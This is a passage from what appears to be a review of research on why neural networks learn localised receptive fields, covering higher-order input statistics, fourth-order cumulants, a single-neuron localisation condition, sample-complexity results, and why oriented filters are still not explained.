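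With a small gain, the image stays nearly Gaussian. With a gain of 1, each pixel has a uniform distribution, which has an excess kurtosis of −1.2. With a large gain, most pixels are close to one of two values, and sharp edges separate the light regions from the dark ones.

They trained a two-layer network with 100 hidden units and no built-in convolutions to distinguish 28 × 28 images with short-range correlations from images with long-range ones. About half of the hidden units developed localised filters, which together covered the image and resembled those of a convolutional network trained on the same kind of task. The filters of the other half became combinations of waves.

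When Gaussian images with the same covariance replaced the originals, accuracy was only slightly lower, but no filter became localised. Only the higher-order structure differed between the two data sets, so this experiment shows cause and effect, which the kurtosis curves on ImageNet cannot show.

To find out which part of that structure matters, Ingrosso and Goldt wrote the fourth-order cumulant tensor as a weighted sum of terms, each made of all products of four entries of one vector, called a factor. The spiked cumulant model has a single factor, v, whereas the artificial images have many localised factors at different positions. In a simplified model with one neuron, the width of the learned filter closely followed that of the leading factor. The localisation disappeared when they removed the fourth-order cumulant from the training equation.

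Székely and colleagues used similar images to study the number of samples. Their networks had to distinguish one-dimensional images of d = 20 pixels from Gaussian ones with the same mean and covariance. They varied how far the first-layer weights moved in training, from full feature learning to almost lazy training, and measured localisation with

Σᵢ wᵢ⁴ / (Σᵢ wᵢ²)²

which is 1 if a single pixel has all the weight and 1/d if all pixels have equal weight.

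As n increased, the leading factor of the sample cumulant and the network's weights both became localised slightly before the best network began to solve the task. A plausible explanation is that sampling noise hides the localised factors in small data sets, so the network has nothing to learn from until they emerge, but the order of events alone does not prove this.

The laziest network failed even with 20,000 samples (1,000d). That is 50 times d² but only an eighth of d⁴, the number that theory suggests for fixed features on a fourth-order task, so the failure fits the theory.

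### Which images produce localised filters?

Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, derived a condition for localisation in a single ReLU neuron that separates long-range from short-range correlations. Early in training, the weights follow approximately

dw/dt ∝ φ(c) − (Σ₀ + Σ₁)w

Here Σ₀ and Σ₁ are the covariance matrices of the two classes, and cᵢ is the correlation between pixel i and the projection w·x in the long-range class. The function φ acts on each entry of c separately, and its shape depends on the distribution of a single pixel.

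For small correlations, φ(c) is about 0.80c. If the pixels have negative excess kurtosis, φ tends to rise faster than this line as c grows. For pixels of ±1, φ(0.9) is 0.96, compared with 0.72 on the line. Pixels that are already strongly correlated with the neuron's output then gain weight faster than the rest, and the filter contracts to a small region. If the excess kurtosis is positive, φ tends to flatten and the filter becomes a wave.

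Simulations confirmed the condition for two families of artificial images. In a further test, integrating the equation predicted the exact position of the filter's peak in 26 of 28 runs.

High kurtosis of the projections is not enough to produce localised filters. Lufkin and colleagues tested a heavy-tailed distribution whose density is constant on ellipsoids. All its projections have infinite kurtosis, yet the neuron learned a wave. In Ingrosso and Goldt's experiments, the projections' excess kurtosis fell below zero as the filters became localised, whereas it rose in the ImageNet networks. The rise on ImageNet therefore does not explain why those filters are localised.

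FastICA found localised filters in artificial images whose pixels had an excess kurtosis of 7.66, whereas the theory predicts that the neuron would learn waves from the same images. FastICA can use non-Gaussianity of either sign, but the sign determines the shape of the neuron's filter. ICA may therefore be a less exact model of feature learning in networks than their similar filters on photographs suggest. Lufkin and colleagues did not test their condition on natural images.

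### Orientation is still missing

The localised filters in these models have no preferred orientation, unlike Gabor filters. Ricci and colleagues describe finding a data model that yields localised, oriented filters as an open challenge, and the newer work has not met it. In the Fourier model, the informative directions are waves that extend across the whole image. *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* suggests using wavelets instead, which are localised in both position and frequency.

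A better data model may not be enough either, because the training task also matters. *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (2026) studies networks that learn to give similar outputs for altered versions of the same image. Almost all of the 256 filters in its convolutional networks were waves, although the training images were real. The networks learned waves even from CelebA's face photographs, whose statistics depend strongly on position. The paper attributes this to the photographs' Fourier coefficients, which are still approximately Gaussian and have nearly uncorrelated squares.
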